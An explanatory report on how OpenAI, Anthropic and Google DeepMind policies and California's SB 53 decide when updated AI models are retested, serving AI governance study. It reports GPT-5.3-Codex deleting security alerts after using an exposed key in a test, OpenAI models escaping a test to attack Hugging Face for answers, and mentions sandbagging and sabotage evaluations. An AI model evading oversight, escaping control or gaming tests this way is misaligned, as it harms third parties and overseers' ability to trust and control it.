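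METR's evaluation of GPT-5 lists the assumptions behind its conclusion that the model was unlikely to pose certain catastrophic risks. One was that OpenAI knew of no internal tools or techniques that would drastically improve the model's performance. METR also thought that a model could fake its results undetected only after an unlikely jump in its abilities or affordances, or an unlikely shift in how faithfully its reasoning reflected its behaviour. METR didn't intend the list as a rule for updates, but a developer could use a similar list that way and retest whenever a new tool made an assumption false.

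### A coding tool that uploaded users' files in 2026

In 2026, Grok's command-line tool for programmers could upload the entire folder it was run in to xAI's cloud storage, according to Willison's *xai-org/grok-build, now open source*. One user reported running it in a home directory and seeing it upload security keys, a password database, documents and photos.

xAI disabled the feature, and Musk promised to delete all the data that users had uploaded. The company also released the tool's code, which let outsiders inspect it. Willison had seen no official explanation of why the tool behaved this way, so it isn't clear whether an update introduced the problem or it had been there from the start.

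The software around the model uploaded the files, so a system card for the model would not have helped, and the repair didn't need new weights. The model could have refused every harmful request in a test while the files still left the user's computer. To find the fault, xAI would have had to check what data the program could read and where it could send that data.

### How much to retest after a small change

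These cases are a good argument for assessing the whole system after any change, but nobody could do that in full. More than 400 outside testers spent over 5,000 hours on GPT-5, and METR's part alone took three weeks. xAI, by contrast, rewrote Grok 4's prompt and amended the new wording shortly afterwards.

A compromise is for the developer to log every change to prompts, routing, filters and tools, rerun a fixed set of automated tests after each one, and keep the full assessment for changes that give the system new tools or permissions.

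Some developers already do parts of this. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) reports that only two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, were publishing their system prompts by November 2025. Anthropic's log showed three updates each for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4, up from one each that summer, so running an automated test after every logged change would have added little work. The log covers Claude's website and apps but not its API, and it omits some tool descriptions. Abraham and Bucknall propose making such logs compulsory for all these parts of a system, with a full re-evaluation when abilities or refusals change significantly.

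xAI's simulations after the July incident were a rerun of selected tests, and so was OpenAI's work on dots after it rewrote the agents' confirmation policy. For GPT-5.1, which kept automatic routing but also brought new models, OpenAI published updated baseline safety scores and reported that its safety measures were largely the same as for GPT-5. ChatGPT agent and dots are the nearest examples of a new assessment because of new tools.

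A fixed test set has to be large enough to reveal a modest change. In the routing example, a test of 1,000 requests would produce about 16 failures before the change and 28 after it. Chance alone would produce a gap that large about 7% of the time, so a developer might reasonably dismiss it. With 5,000 requests, the expected failures rise to 80 and 140, and chance alone would almost never produce that gap. Automated tests make a test of that size practical, at least for faults that another model can grade.

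The same tests become less informative with repeated use. Abraham and Bucknall warn that developers may tune their systems to the reference tests while behaviour changes in areas the tests don't cover. They suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders keep some of them secret. Old results for a component can also be misleading. OpenAI reused ChatGPT agent's biology filters for GPT-5 without retesting them separately. When the UK AI Security Institute attacked the combined system, it found one jailbreak that got past every layer, and OpenAI then began fixing it. The case doesn't show whether a separate retest of the filters would have found the jailbreak, but it is a good reason to include some attacks on the complete product in the fixed set of tests.

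Wording and permissions are also harder to separate than the middle course suggests. OpenAI's confirmation policy tells agents when to ask the user before acting, and deleting a sentence from it can have much the same effect as granting a new permission. Developers should therefore decide how much to test a change by what it allows the system to do, even if only a prompt has changed.

A rule triggered by logged changes would still have missed the July incident, because xAI did not know it had changed Grok's instructions. A developer can guard against this by running the fixed tests on the live product at regular intervals, even when no one has reported a change. If xAI had run them every hour and included a few extremist threads, it might have found the problem during the night of 7 July.

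## How OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind decide when to retest

Automated tests are quick enough to run after every change, but a full assessment of severe risks can require outside experts and weeks of work. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each published a policy that includes conditions for repeating a full assessment. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with policies of this kind by December 2025. The policies are voluntary and cover only very serious harms. OpenAI calls a harm severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people or does hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage, a threshold that GPT-4o's flattery came nowhere near.

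### Compute as a trigger

The earliest policies set numerical thresholds for retesting. In September 2023 Anthropic promised to evaluate its models after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of a training run, and also every three months. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical LessWrong post about the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, quotes the passage. Three months later, in its *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), OpenAI said it would run evaluations as often as needed to catch any "non-trivial capability change", including after every increase of more than twofold in effective compute and every major algorithmic breakthrough. Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, aimed to test models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of fine-tuning progress. AGORA's *Google DeepMind Frontier Safety Framework Version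 1.0* marks that framework as defunct.

Effective compute is training computation adjusted for improvements in algorithms. If a developer uses three times as much computation and its algorithms become three times as efficient, effective compute grows ninefold. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company uses these figures as an example of one year's ordinary progress. At that rate, the time needed to reach a given multiple is:

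months = 12 × ln(multiple) ÷ ln(9)

| Compute trigger | Months to reach it at ninefold growth a year |
|---|---|
| Twofold (OpenAI, 2023) | 3.8 |
| Fourfold (Anthropic, 2023) | 7.6 |
| Sixfold (Google DeepMind, 2024) | 9.8 |

Anthropic's three-month condition would have been met twice before its compute condition was met, and Google DeepMind's three times. Elapsed time would therefore have triggered most retests under both policies. The ninefold rate is only an illustration, though, and a single very large training run can exceed any of these multiples.

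A compute trigger can cause a false alarm. GPT-4.5 was OpenAI's largest model when it came out, and the company found no significant increase in risk. A compute trigger can also miss a real change, which is a more serious error and has become more likely. OpenAI explains in the second version of its *Preparedness Framework* (2025) that advances in reasoning can unlock new abilities with less training. Tools and extra computing time per answer add nothing to training compute, so a rule based on effective compute alone would treat GPT-5 Pro as identical to the ordinary reasoning model it was built from.

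Effective compute is also hard to measure. A developer can look up how much computation it used, but must estimate how much more efficient its algorithms have become. Outsiders seldom have the figures to check that estimate.

### Time, test scores and judgement

A calendar trigger is the easiest kind to verify because it sets a date by which testing must be finished. When Anthropic revised its policy in October 2024, it admitted in *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* that it had completed one set of evaluations three days late.

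The weakness of a fixed schedule is that models don't improve at a steady rate. A developer might spend three months on formatting and then add a dangerous skill in a week. Anthropic moved from three months to six for a different reason. It found that testing every three months forced its teams to prioritise frequent evaluations over more thorough ones and better methods. The LessWrong post calls the new rule weaker than the original. It also criticises Anthropic's promise to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, and says a commitment to complete one at least every six months would have been preferable. An Anthropic employee who had worked on the revision replied in the comments that they didn't understand this objection. The complaint seems fair but minor. If the checks are frequent, the two rules are almost the same, though under the critic's version an outsider can tell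 when the company has missed a deadline.

Test scores come closer to what a safety policy is about. In Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), in force until early 2026, a model needed a comprehensive assessment if it was "notably more capable" than the last model to have had one. A model met this standard in either of two ways:

- It did notably better on automated tests in risk-relevant subjects, by an amount equivalent to at least four times the effective compute.
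- Six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out capability had accumulated.

The first condition depends on a gain in test scores, expressed as an amount of effective compute. Presumably Anthropic estimated how much extra effective compute would normally produce such a gain. This condition catches improvements from better training methods that use no extra compute, which a trigger based only on compute could miss. The second condition is based on elapsed time because, as Anthropic acknowledges in the policy, it had no metric for the effect of post-training improvements.

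Test scores understate a model's abilities when testers don't get its best performance. The employee who replied on LessWrong conceded that there had been "significant under-elicitation" of this kind in Anthropic's earlier tests, but argued that the models were so far from the danger thresholds that better testing would probably not have changed the conclusion. That was reasonable in 2024, but the argument gets weaker as models approach a threshold, and OpenAI now has a model past its highest cybersecurity threshold. A model may also deliberately underperform. OpenAI lists this as a research topic in its 2025 framework and says it would respond by finding a test method that overcomes the problem or by assuming a conservative upper bound.

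Companies can use judgement to catch updates that numerical thresholds miss. Under Anthropic's 2025 policy, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the executive in charge of carrying it out, could order a comprehensive assessment even if a model met neither condition. This power can only add tests. Replacing the thresholds with judgement is riskier, because the people deciding whether an update matters usually also want to release it.

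### How small updates add up

Any trigger based on an increase needs a baseline. Suppose a policy requires a full assessment after a fourfold increase in effective compute, and a developer releases five updates that each multiply effective compute by 1.35.

| Update | Compared with the previous release | Compared with the last fully assessed model |
|---|---|---|
| First | 1.35 | 1.35 |
| Second | 1.35 | 1.82 |
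| Third | 1.35 | 2.46 |
| Fourth | 1.35 | 3.32 |
| Fifth | 1.35 | 4.48 |

If the developer compares each update with the previous release, no update comes close to a fourfold increase, and the developer could keep releasing updates of this size indefinitely without a full assessment. If it instead compares them with the last model it fully assessed, the fifth update meets the condition. By the same comparison, OpenAI's old twofold trigger would have required evaluations at the third update, and Google DeepMind's sixfold trigger would have required them at the sixth, which reaches 6.05 times the baseline.

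Even with the right baseline, small errors can delay an assessment, including unintentional ones. If the developer estimates each step at 1.30 when it is really 1.35, its total after five updates is only 3.71, which is too low to trigger the assessment.

Anthropic's 2025 policy used the safer baseline, the last model that had undergone a comprehensive assessment. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also uses the safer baseline, comparing a new version with the last checkpoint (a saved state of the model) that went through what the company calls a critical capability assessment. Lighter tests in between don't change the baseline.

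OpenAI's 2025 framework is less clear about the baseline. It covers incremental updates that bring "unexpectedly significant increases in capability", but OpenAI does not specify whether it measures the increase from the previous release or from the last model it tested. The word "unexpectedly" is also odd, since a large increase is just as risky when the developer expects it. The framework's general rule has a clearer baseline. It applies to any deployment with a plausible chance of reaching a danger threshold. This threshold is a fixed level of ability, so the rule covers a model that reaches it through a series of small updates. However, OpenAI still has to notice when a small update brings the model within range of the threshold.

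Anthropic's current baseline is all models whose risks it has publicly analysed, in a full risk report, a system card or another document. This baseline is easier to reset than the old one. If each of the five updates came with a system card containing a short risk analysis, Anthropic could compare each new model with its immediate predecessor and find a modest gain every time. It now relies on regularly scheduled reports to catch the cumulative gain.

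### What OpenAI counts as a covered deployment

OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework on 15 April 2025. It has since announced a rewrite, but its post *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September 2026, still links to the 2025 version.

OpenAI's framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that might plausibly reach a capability threshold, if the risks aren't addressed by an existing Safeguards Report (OpenAI's internal account of its protections). It gives four examples. The first is every frontier model OpenAI plans to release. The second is any agent that substantially advances the frontier, including significant agents used only inside the company. The third is an incremental update or distilled model (a smaller model trained to imitate a larger one) that turns out to be unexpectedly capable. The fourth is a significant change in how OpenAI deploys an existing model, such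 as letting customers fine-tune it, releasing its weights or adding major features, if the change means the earlier reports no longer reasonably apply.

This last example makes OpenAI's trigger the broadest of the three companies' on paper. It can require a new assessment even when the weights haven't changed, as when a chatbot gains a terminal and access to email. But under a footnote, if OpenAI has found that a model is below the High threshold, versions it fine-tunes, distils or quantizes from that model will "ordinarily" need no extra safety measures, unless there is reason to suspect a significant gain in capability. The footnote doesn't make clear whether this also applies to a version fine-tuned from an earlier fine-tuned version that OpenAI never tested.

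A covered model first goes through automated tests, which OpenAI calls scalable evaluations. Each test has a preset score that suggests the model may have reached a threshold. The Safety Advisory Group, a committee of OpenAI staff, reviews the results and can order "deep dives", such as laboratory studies or work by outside experts. A minor update can stop after the first stage, which saves effort. OpenAI put the August 2026 versions of GPT-5.6 Sol and Luna through capability tests even though it kept the old names.

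OpenAI says in its framework that capability tests should approximate what a determined adversary could get from a model, including by using "the highest-capability tier of system settings". Using results from an ordinary setting as a proxy for a Pro setting is hard to reconcile with that aim unless the model is well below the next threshold.

GPT-4.1 came out one day before the revision, so the 2023 framework, in which OpenAI promised to catch any non-trivial change in capability, still applied at launch. That framework also contained the commitment on fine-tuned models that Steven Adler accused OpenAI of dropping. OpenAI had promised to fine-tune copies of a model for a particular kind of misuse and test them to see the worst the model could do. The promise concerned how to test, so it didn't depend on whether GPT-4.1 was itself a fine-tuned version of another model. In the 2025 revision,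 OpenAI still calls for testing a version that hardly ever refuses, but mentions fine-tuning only as an example of how to test models whose weights it will release.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a second document for its legal duties, covers California's law on frontier models and the EU Code of Practice. OpenAI (2026) introduced it in May 2026 as an application of the Preparedness Framework, which it called the foundation of its approach. The newer document brings back a fixed schedule, under which OpenAI will decide every six months whether to update the risk report it keeps for each of its most capable models. It can decide against an update if, for example, a better model is less than a month away. The document also says that OpenAI "may" run lighter tests when it releases an updated model, but does not require them.

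### How Anthropic replaced "notably more capable"

Anthropic applied the old test to Claude Opus 4.1, which it released in August 2025, less than three months after Claude Opus 4. In an addendum to the Opus 4 system card, it reported that Opus 4.1 was not "notably more capable" by either measure. So although customers received a new model with its own version number, under the policy it was a continuation of Opus 4 and required no further testing. Anthropic ran a set of automated tests anyway and published the results.

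This is roughly how a good trigger should handle a modest update. Outsiders could check the time condition by comparing the two release dates, but they had to take Anthropic's word for the other condition.

Anthropic dropped the test in version 3.0 of its policy, in February 2026. Under version 3.4, in effect since 8 July 2026, it publishes a Risk Report every three to six months that covers all its publicly deployed models and some internal ones. The reports do not accompany individual releases. Anthropic will publish a separate analysis in between only in two situations:

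- It publicly deploys a model that it judges "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public.
- It determines that an internal model could pose risks, from misalignment or from automated research, that significantly exceed those of every model it has analysed. It then has 30 days.

The trigger used to determine when to test a model, and now determines when to prepare an analysis for publication. "Significantly" has no numerical threshold. The condition for public models depends on capability, while the one for internal models depends on risk, which would include a model that had become less trustworthy without becoming more capable. It isn't clear why a similar decline in a public model shouldn't count.

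An update that falls short of "significantly more capable" can wait for the next Risk Report, which may be months away. Each report describes the situation as of a coverage date up to 30 days before publication. Suppose Anthropic publishes a report on 30 June with a coverage date of 31 May and releases a modest update on 1 June. The next report could appear as late as the end of December, seven months after the update. If Anthropic had withdrawn the model by then, the report might not need to cover it. The update would probably have its own system card, but the old policy required a comprehensive assessment after six months of accumulated improvements, regardless of the company's view of them.

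The new arrangement has some advantages. For each model in a report, Anthropic must present its evidence on capabilities and behaviour, explain its safeguards and discuss the remaining risk. It must also report noteworthy changes in its safeguards since the previous report. The old trigger did not account for those changes because it was based only on the model's capabilities.

### Google DeepMind's two-part test

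Under its current framework, version 3.1 of 17 April 2026, Google DeepMind carries out a critical capability assessment before the first external deployment of a new frontier model. It requires another for a later version only if that version has "meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance" and Google DeepMind believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the risks acceptable. The framework sets no fixed intervals for retesting.

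To apply the first condition, the company compares the origin, size, modality and general benchmark results of checkpoints after each post-training run. For the second, it may run lighter versions of its dangerous-capability tests to confirm that the model is still below the relevant levels.

Although Gemini 3.1 Pro came out two months before Google DeepMind published this wording, it is a useful test case. Its gains on machine-learning research tasks could reasonably count as a material increase. But the model stayed below every critical level, so someone could argue that Google's reasons for accepting the risk still held and no full assessment was necessary. Google knew the model was still below those levels because it had run the full set of tests. The lighter tests are meant to show whether a full assessment is needed before anyone runs one, and for most updates they probably can. They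 are less reliable when nobody has written a quick test for the new ability.

Because the first condition concerns only capability, the framework also would not require a new assessment if an update only weakened the refusals of a model already past a threshold. Google DeepMind says it considers propensities and affordances when identifying risks, and it monitors models after release, but neither practice is part of the test for whether an updated version needs to be reassessed. A new tool doesn't count under that test either, unless Google DeepMind treats it as a new capability of the model.

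A footnote allows Google DeepMind to skip the assessment for a low-risk external deployment, such as one to "a small number of trusted testers", if the responsible internal body accepts the remaining risk. On a reasonable reading, this exception would not have covered the March 2025 release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was open to everyone.

### The case for flexible wording

The companies have two good reasons for moving away from fixed numbers. First, effective compute predicts a model's abilities less well than it did when most gains came from larger training runs, so a threshold based on it would now miss some important updates and flag some trivial ones. Second, testing time is scarce. A team that has to complete a full assessment every quarter has less time to design better tests, and Anthropic's experience suggests that this was a real problem. OpenAI argues in its 2025 framework that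 more frequent releases call for automated tests that can keep up, with occasional deeper studies to check them.

In its 2026 policy, Anthropic also justifies its vague thresholds by saying that AI is developing too rapidly for the company to specify in advance which evaluations will show that a model has become dangerous. In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI, a research organisation that studies AI governance, broadly accepts this kind of candour because it considers honesty about constraints better than commitments a company won't follow. GovAI also worries that other developers will use the revision as an excuse to weaken their own policies, and notes that the new reports still depend largely on what Anthropic chooses to disclose.

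None of this explains why the numerical limits had to be dropped entirely. A developer could require a full assessment after a set time or a set gain in scores and still use judgement to order one sooner, as Anthropic did under its 2025 policy. The main reason Anthropic gives for its 2026 rewrite is that it can't commit to strong safeguards on its own while competitors press ahead. That may justify weaker promises about safeguards, but a developer can retest an updated model without its competitors' cooperation.

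### A test that the developer writes, applies and amends

Critics mainly reply that flexible wording leaves every step to the developer, which decides what counts as a significant update, applies that standard to its own product shortly before a launch, and can change the standard later.

At OpenAI, the Safety Advisory Group decides whether the framework covers a model when this is unclear. The company's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms, makes the final decision on releases and can act without the group. A board committee can review decisions, and the full board can reverse them. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approve each Risk Report, and the board approves changes to the policy in consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body. Google DeepMind's test for updates depends on the company's own beliefs about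 the effect of a new capability.

These arrangements provide some internal checks, but nobody outside the company has a say in whether an update meets the trigger. Anthropic comes closest to outside scrutiny, since it commissions a third party about once a year to review whether it has followed the policy's main procedures, but not whether its conclusions were right. It also commits to an outside review of any Risk Report that has significant redactions and covers a model above its threshold for automated AI research.

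In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz describes flexibility as the new policy's fundamental design principle and says the change broke promises that many people had relied on when making important decisions. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a post on the 2025 revision, calls the new structure more sensible than the old one but concludes that it "isn't much of a commitment", because OpenAI doesn't specify how sure it must be that its safeguards work. The same criticism applies equally to the terms "significant" and "reasonably applicable" in the rules on updates.

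A careful company can use a vague trigger well; Google, for example, ran more tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro than on earlier updates. But outsiders can't distinguish careful use from careless use. If a rule requires an assessment only when a change is "material", a developer can skip the assessment and still comply fully, whereas skipping it under a numerical rule would mean either breaking the rule or misreporting the number.

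### Whether the triggers became looser or tighter

The numbers have weakened or disappeared in all three policies, while the range of things the policies cover has grown.

| Company | Looser | Tighter |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Twofold compute trigger gone by 2025 | Changed deployment conditions and significant internal agents named in 2025 |
| Anthropic | Three months became six in 2024; both numerical conditions gone in 2026 | Reports on all public models every three to six months from 2026 |
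| Google DeepMind | Sixfold and three-month intervals gone | Some risks tracked at a lower level of capability from 2026 |

The last entry refers to Google DeepMind's new "Tracked Capability Levels". According to *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, these levels trigger proportionate assessment and safeguards when a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. Because the threshold is lower, an update can trigger this process with a smaller gain in capability.

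The policies have become looser about when an update must be retested. In 2024, a reader could work out roughly when each company was due to run its next round of tests. Today only Anthropic's reports come at a predictable interval, and whether a particular update must be assessed depends on words like "significant" and "material" in all three policies. OpenAI was not very open about loosening its policy. The list of twelve key changes in its 2025 framework doesn't mention the twofold trigger, so a reader would have to compare the two versions to notice its removal.

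OpenAI may change its policy again soon. On 18 August 2026, the company said it was rewriting the framework because its models were approaching or reaching the critical thresholds, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). It had also paused some training and was introducing safeguards earlier in development. In the 2025 version, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached the Critical level. Two weeks after announcing the rewrite, it rated Astra Critical for cybersecurity under the existing framework and released the model two days later.

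## GPT-5.3-Codex and California's rule on "substantially modified" models

Developers still choose what their safety policies contain, but since 1 January 2026 California has required the largest of them to publish a policy and follow it. The law, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), also requires a public report whenever a developer releases a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. Five weeks after the law took effect, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, and a watchdog group accused the company of violating it.

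### Which models the law covers

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025, was the first state law aimed specifically at frontier AI, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law, as reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and a frontier developer as anyone who has trained or started to train one. A frontier developer that, together with its affiliates, had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year is a "large frontier developer" and has more duties.

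The computation counted towards the threshold includes the original training run and any fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification the developer later applies. Suppose a company trains a model with 8 × 10²⁵ operations, which is below the threshold, and then uses another 3 × 10²⁵ for reinforcement learning. The total is now 1.1 × 10²⁶, which is above the threshold, so the model has become a frontier model.

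Once a model has passed the threshold, every version its developer trains from it is past the threshold too, even if the update took an afternoon. The threshold therefore can't separate large updates from small ones, and that distinction depends on the phrase "substantially modified."

The threshold also doesn't depend on how a model compares with its rivals. OpenAI justified not publishing a system card for GPT-4.1 by calling it "not a frontier model", but under SB 53 that justification would work only if training GPT-4.1 had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations. A small model could also fall below the threshold, and so outside the law, even if it were very capable.

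### What the report must contain

The developer has to publish a transparency report on its website before it deploys the model or at the same time. Every frontier developer must give its website, a way to contact it, the model's release date, the languages and kinds of output the model supports, its intended uses and any general restrictions on use. A large developer must also summarise:

- its assessments of catastrophic risk and their results
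- the extent to which outside evaluators were involved
- any other steps it took to follow its own safety policy for that model.

A system card or model card that includes this information is enough. Developers may redact trade secrets and security details if they explain why. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk of contributing, in a single incident, to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer could meet these requirements without reporting flattery like GPT-4o's.

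SB 53 sets the deadline that the White House and Seoul commitments lacked. It defines deployment as making a model available to a third party for use, unless the main purpose is to develop or evaluate the model. Google's "experimental" release of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which was free to the public and came 22 days before the first model card, would be hard to fit into that exception.

But the law requires developers to publish information, not to run new tests. A large developer summarises whatever assessments it carried out under its own policy. If it can release an update under that policy based on old results, it can apparently report just that.

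### A phrase the developer defines

SB 53 doesn't define "substantially modified". It requires large developers to publish a policy describing how they decide when their models are "substantially modified enough to require disclosures". Smaller frontier developers must also report modified versions but don't have to write such a policy, so they have no definition to follow. It is also unclear whether a new system prompt or tool could ever count, because the law defines an AI model broadly as a "machine-based system" but classifies a model as frontier based on its training.

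Plural Policy's *SB 53* (2025) describes an earlier California law with similar wording, which requires developers to document their training data and to do so again for each "substantial modification" of a generative AI system. The state has no plan to clarify "substantially modified" in SB 53. From 2027, its Department of Technology will recommend annual updates to three definitions, but not to that phrase. According to a California State Assembly analysis, an earlier draft of the bill would have let the attorney general adjust by regulation which developers it covered, but legislators removed that power.

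There is a case for leaving the definition to developers. The policy writer Dean Ball has argued that SB 53's lack of prescription may be a strength because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to set the best standards. The compute triggers in the companies' early policies support this argument, since they became outdated within about two years. Gallagher replies in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that companies now judge themselves by standards they write. She suggests independent standard-setters like those in accounting. She writes for the Midas Project, the watchdog group that brought the complaint about GPT-5.3-Codex.

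The law does give a developer's definition some force, because a large developer that breaks its own policy faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. The same maximum applies if it fails to publish a required report, makes a materially false statement about its compliance or fails to report a serious incident. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. Gallagher considers the amount too small to deter a company like OpenAI, which was valued at $730 billion.

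Making policies binding may also make them vaguer, since a vague promise is harder to break. Gallagher says that just before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate, much thinner document to comply with it and kept its more detailed Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary.

### The first "High" rating for cybersecurity

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for long programming tasks, on 5 February 2026. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), published the same day, describes it as combining the coding performance of GPT-5.2-Codex with the reasoning and professional knowledge of GPT-5.2. It was the first model that OpenAI treated as High for cybersecurity. OpenAI had written in its *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* card the previous November that it expected models to cross the High threshold soon.

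OpenAI had no definitive proof that GPT-5.3-Codex had reached the High level, but it applied the rating because it couldn't rule that out. The model was the first to pass OpenAI's warning thresholds on all three of its cybersecurity tests. The table compares the model with the previous Codex model.

| Test | GPT-5.2-Codex | GPT-5.3-Codex |
|---|---|---|
| Simulated network attacks, OpenAI | 8 of 15 scenarios | 12 of 15 scenarios |
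| Exploiting flaws in web applications, OpenAI | 87% | 90% |
| Simulated network attacks, Irregular | 68% | 86% |
| Finding and exploiting flaws, Irregular | 75% | 72% |
| Evading detection, Irregular | 52% | 53% |
| Sabotaging another model when told to, Apollo Research (maximum 1) | 0.66 | 0.88 |

Irregular, a security company, tested the model for OpenAI. The model improved mostly at long, multi-step attacks and at sabotage. It scored about the same as the older model on OpenAI's biology tests and slightly worse on a set of OpenAI's own research problems. A developer that judged this update by an average across subjects could easily have missed the important gains in attacks and sabotage.

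In one scenario, GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms while breaking into a simulated network. It found a key in a log that the testers had left exposed, used it to get into the alarm system and deleted the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the oversight, the model kept trying similar things without success.

### The dispute over safeguards

The Midas Project then complained that OpenAI did not appear to have put safeguards against misalignment in place for GPT-5.3-Codex, as Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*. These safeguards are protections in case a model deceives its developers, sabotages their research or hides its abilities while OpenAI is using it internally. The Preparedness Framework seemed to require them for a model rated High for cybersecurity. If they were missing, OpenAI had broken its own policy, and SB 53 forbids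 companies from doing that. The complaint was not about whether GPT-5.3-Codex was a new or substantially modified model, and OpenAI had published a system card for it on the day of release.

OpenAI answered that the framework required those safeguards only when High cybersecurity capability came "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It said in the system card that it had "recently realized" the framework's wording was ambiguous, and promised to clarify it in later versions. A spokesperson told Fortune that OpenAI was confident it had complied with the law. The model had not shown long-range autonomy in proxy tests, and the company's experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, agreed.

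Nathan Calvin of Encode, a group that campaigns for AI safety, read the documents and didn't find them ambiguous. According to Gallagher, neither did Zvi Mowshowitz or Steven Adler. The Midas Project added that OpenAI should have cleared up any ambiguity before the release, and that a less advanced OpenAI model had already topped public rankings for completing tasks autonomously.

OpenAI may well have always intended this reading of its framework, but the reading is hard to apply in practice because the company had no robust test for long-range autonomy, as it admitted in the card. The card also contains some evidence that the model had such autonomy. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation found that the model was still producing new results on difficult cybersecurity tasks after tens of hours. OpenAI itself thought the network tests suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy".

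OpenAI also handled uncertainty about the two capabilities differently. It couldn't rule out High cybersecurity capability, so it assumed the model had it. It couldn't measure long-range autonomy well either, but it concluded from proxies that the safeguards weren't necessary. OpenAI had been monitoring its internal use of Codex models for five months, and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring checked activity only after the fact, and OpenAI conceded that this wouldn't have been adequate for a formal report on safeguards.

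The same kind of dispute could arise over "substantially modified", and no independent body could settle it before the model goes out.

### What the attorney general has done

The attorney general's office told Fortune in February that it was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. No enforcement action over GPT-5.3-Codex is publicly known.

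Attorney General Rob Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 over a later event, according to Huo's *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks* (2026). In July, OpenAI models had escaped from an internal cybersecurity test and attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data, apparently to steal the test's answers. The California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) records a formal investigation announced in August and a subpoena at the end of September.

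California alleges that OpenAI misled and endangered the public by developing and testing models without adequate safeguards, according to the California Department of Justice's *It's the Golden State, not the Wild West* (2026). The heading of the department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. However, the complaint's allegation that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies" resembles the Midas Project's allegation.

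The attack also revived the February dispute. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, argued in an interview that a model able to hack Hugging Face plainly had long-range autonomy, and asked where the safeguards were (Nolan, 2026, *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has already crossed its own red lines*). According to the state, the attack lasted about two and a half days and involved hundreds of agents. The attack is good evidence about the models involved, GPT-5.6 Sol and stronger unreleased ones, but it doesn't show what GPT-5.3-Codex could do five months earlier.

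### Version numbers as a guide to capability

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max solved nine of OpenAI's network scenarios, GPT-5.2-Codex solved eight, and GPT-5.3-Codex solved twelve. Each update added 0.1 to the version number, and a reader of the release notes would have taken GPT-5.3-Codex for a modest update.

Later point releases have also brought large gains. The research group Epoch AI merges many benchmarks into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In *The Epoch Brief* of 11 November 2026, it reported a score of 169 for GPT-6 Astra and a record of 174 for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2. Six days later it reported that GPT-6.2 Astra had roughly tied the record. The best score on the index had been rising by about 14 points a year since September 2024, so the gain from GPT-6 to GPT-6.2 amounts to:

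5 ÷ 14 × 12 ≈ 4.3 months of progress at the frontier

Epoch AI reported the new score about two and a half months after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. The estimate is rough, because a tie is approximate and a small error in either model's score would move it by weeks. It is still a lot of progress for an update that kept the main version number.

Sometimes the large gain in capability does come with a new whole version number. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (1 December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute reported that both Astra versions compromised its hardest simulated company network without help in every completed run. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never done so. The institute had turned off the models' safeguards, the network had no active defenders, and a set-up error gave the models some extra access at the start. On this test, the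 large improvement came with GPT-6. The point release showed no further gain, but the test could hardly have shown one because GPT-6 Astra already succeeded every time.

A rule based on the main version number would therefore have flagged GPT-6 Astra but not GPT-5.3-Codex. A rule based on an overall capability score would do better, but it could still miss an update that improves a model in only one dangerous subject, so developers need a separate score for each risk they track.

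A model's capabilities can also improve sharply without a change of name. On 12 February 2026, Google updated Gemini 3's Deep Think mode. The updated mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, though part of the difference presumably came from Deep Think's extra computing time. When the Midas Project asked about new risk evaluations, Google replied that Deep Think ran on Gemini 3 Pro and that the existing evaluations applied. It later said it had also run further safety tests. A week after the update, Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own model card, and Gallagher infers that the updated Deep Think had been running on this new model.

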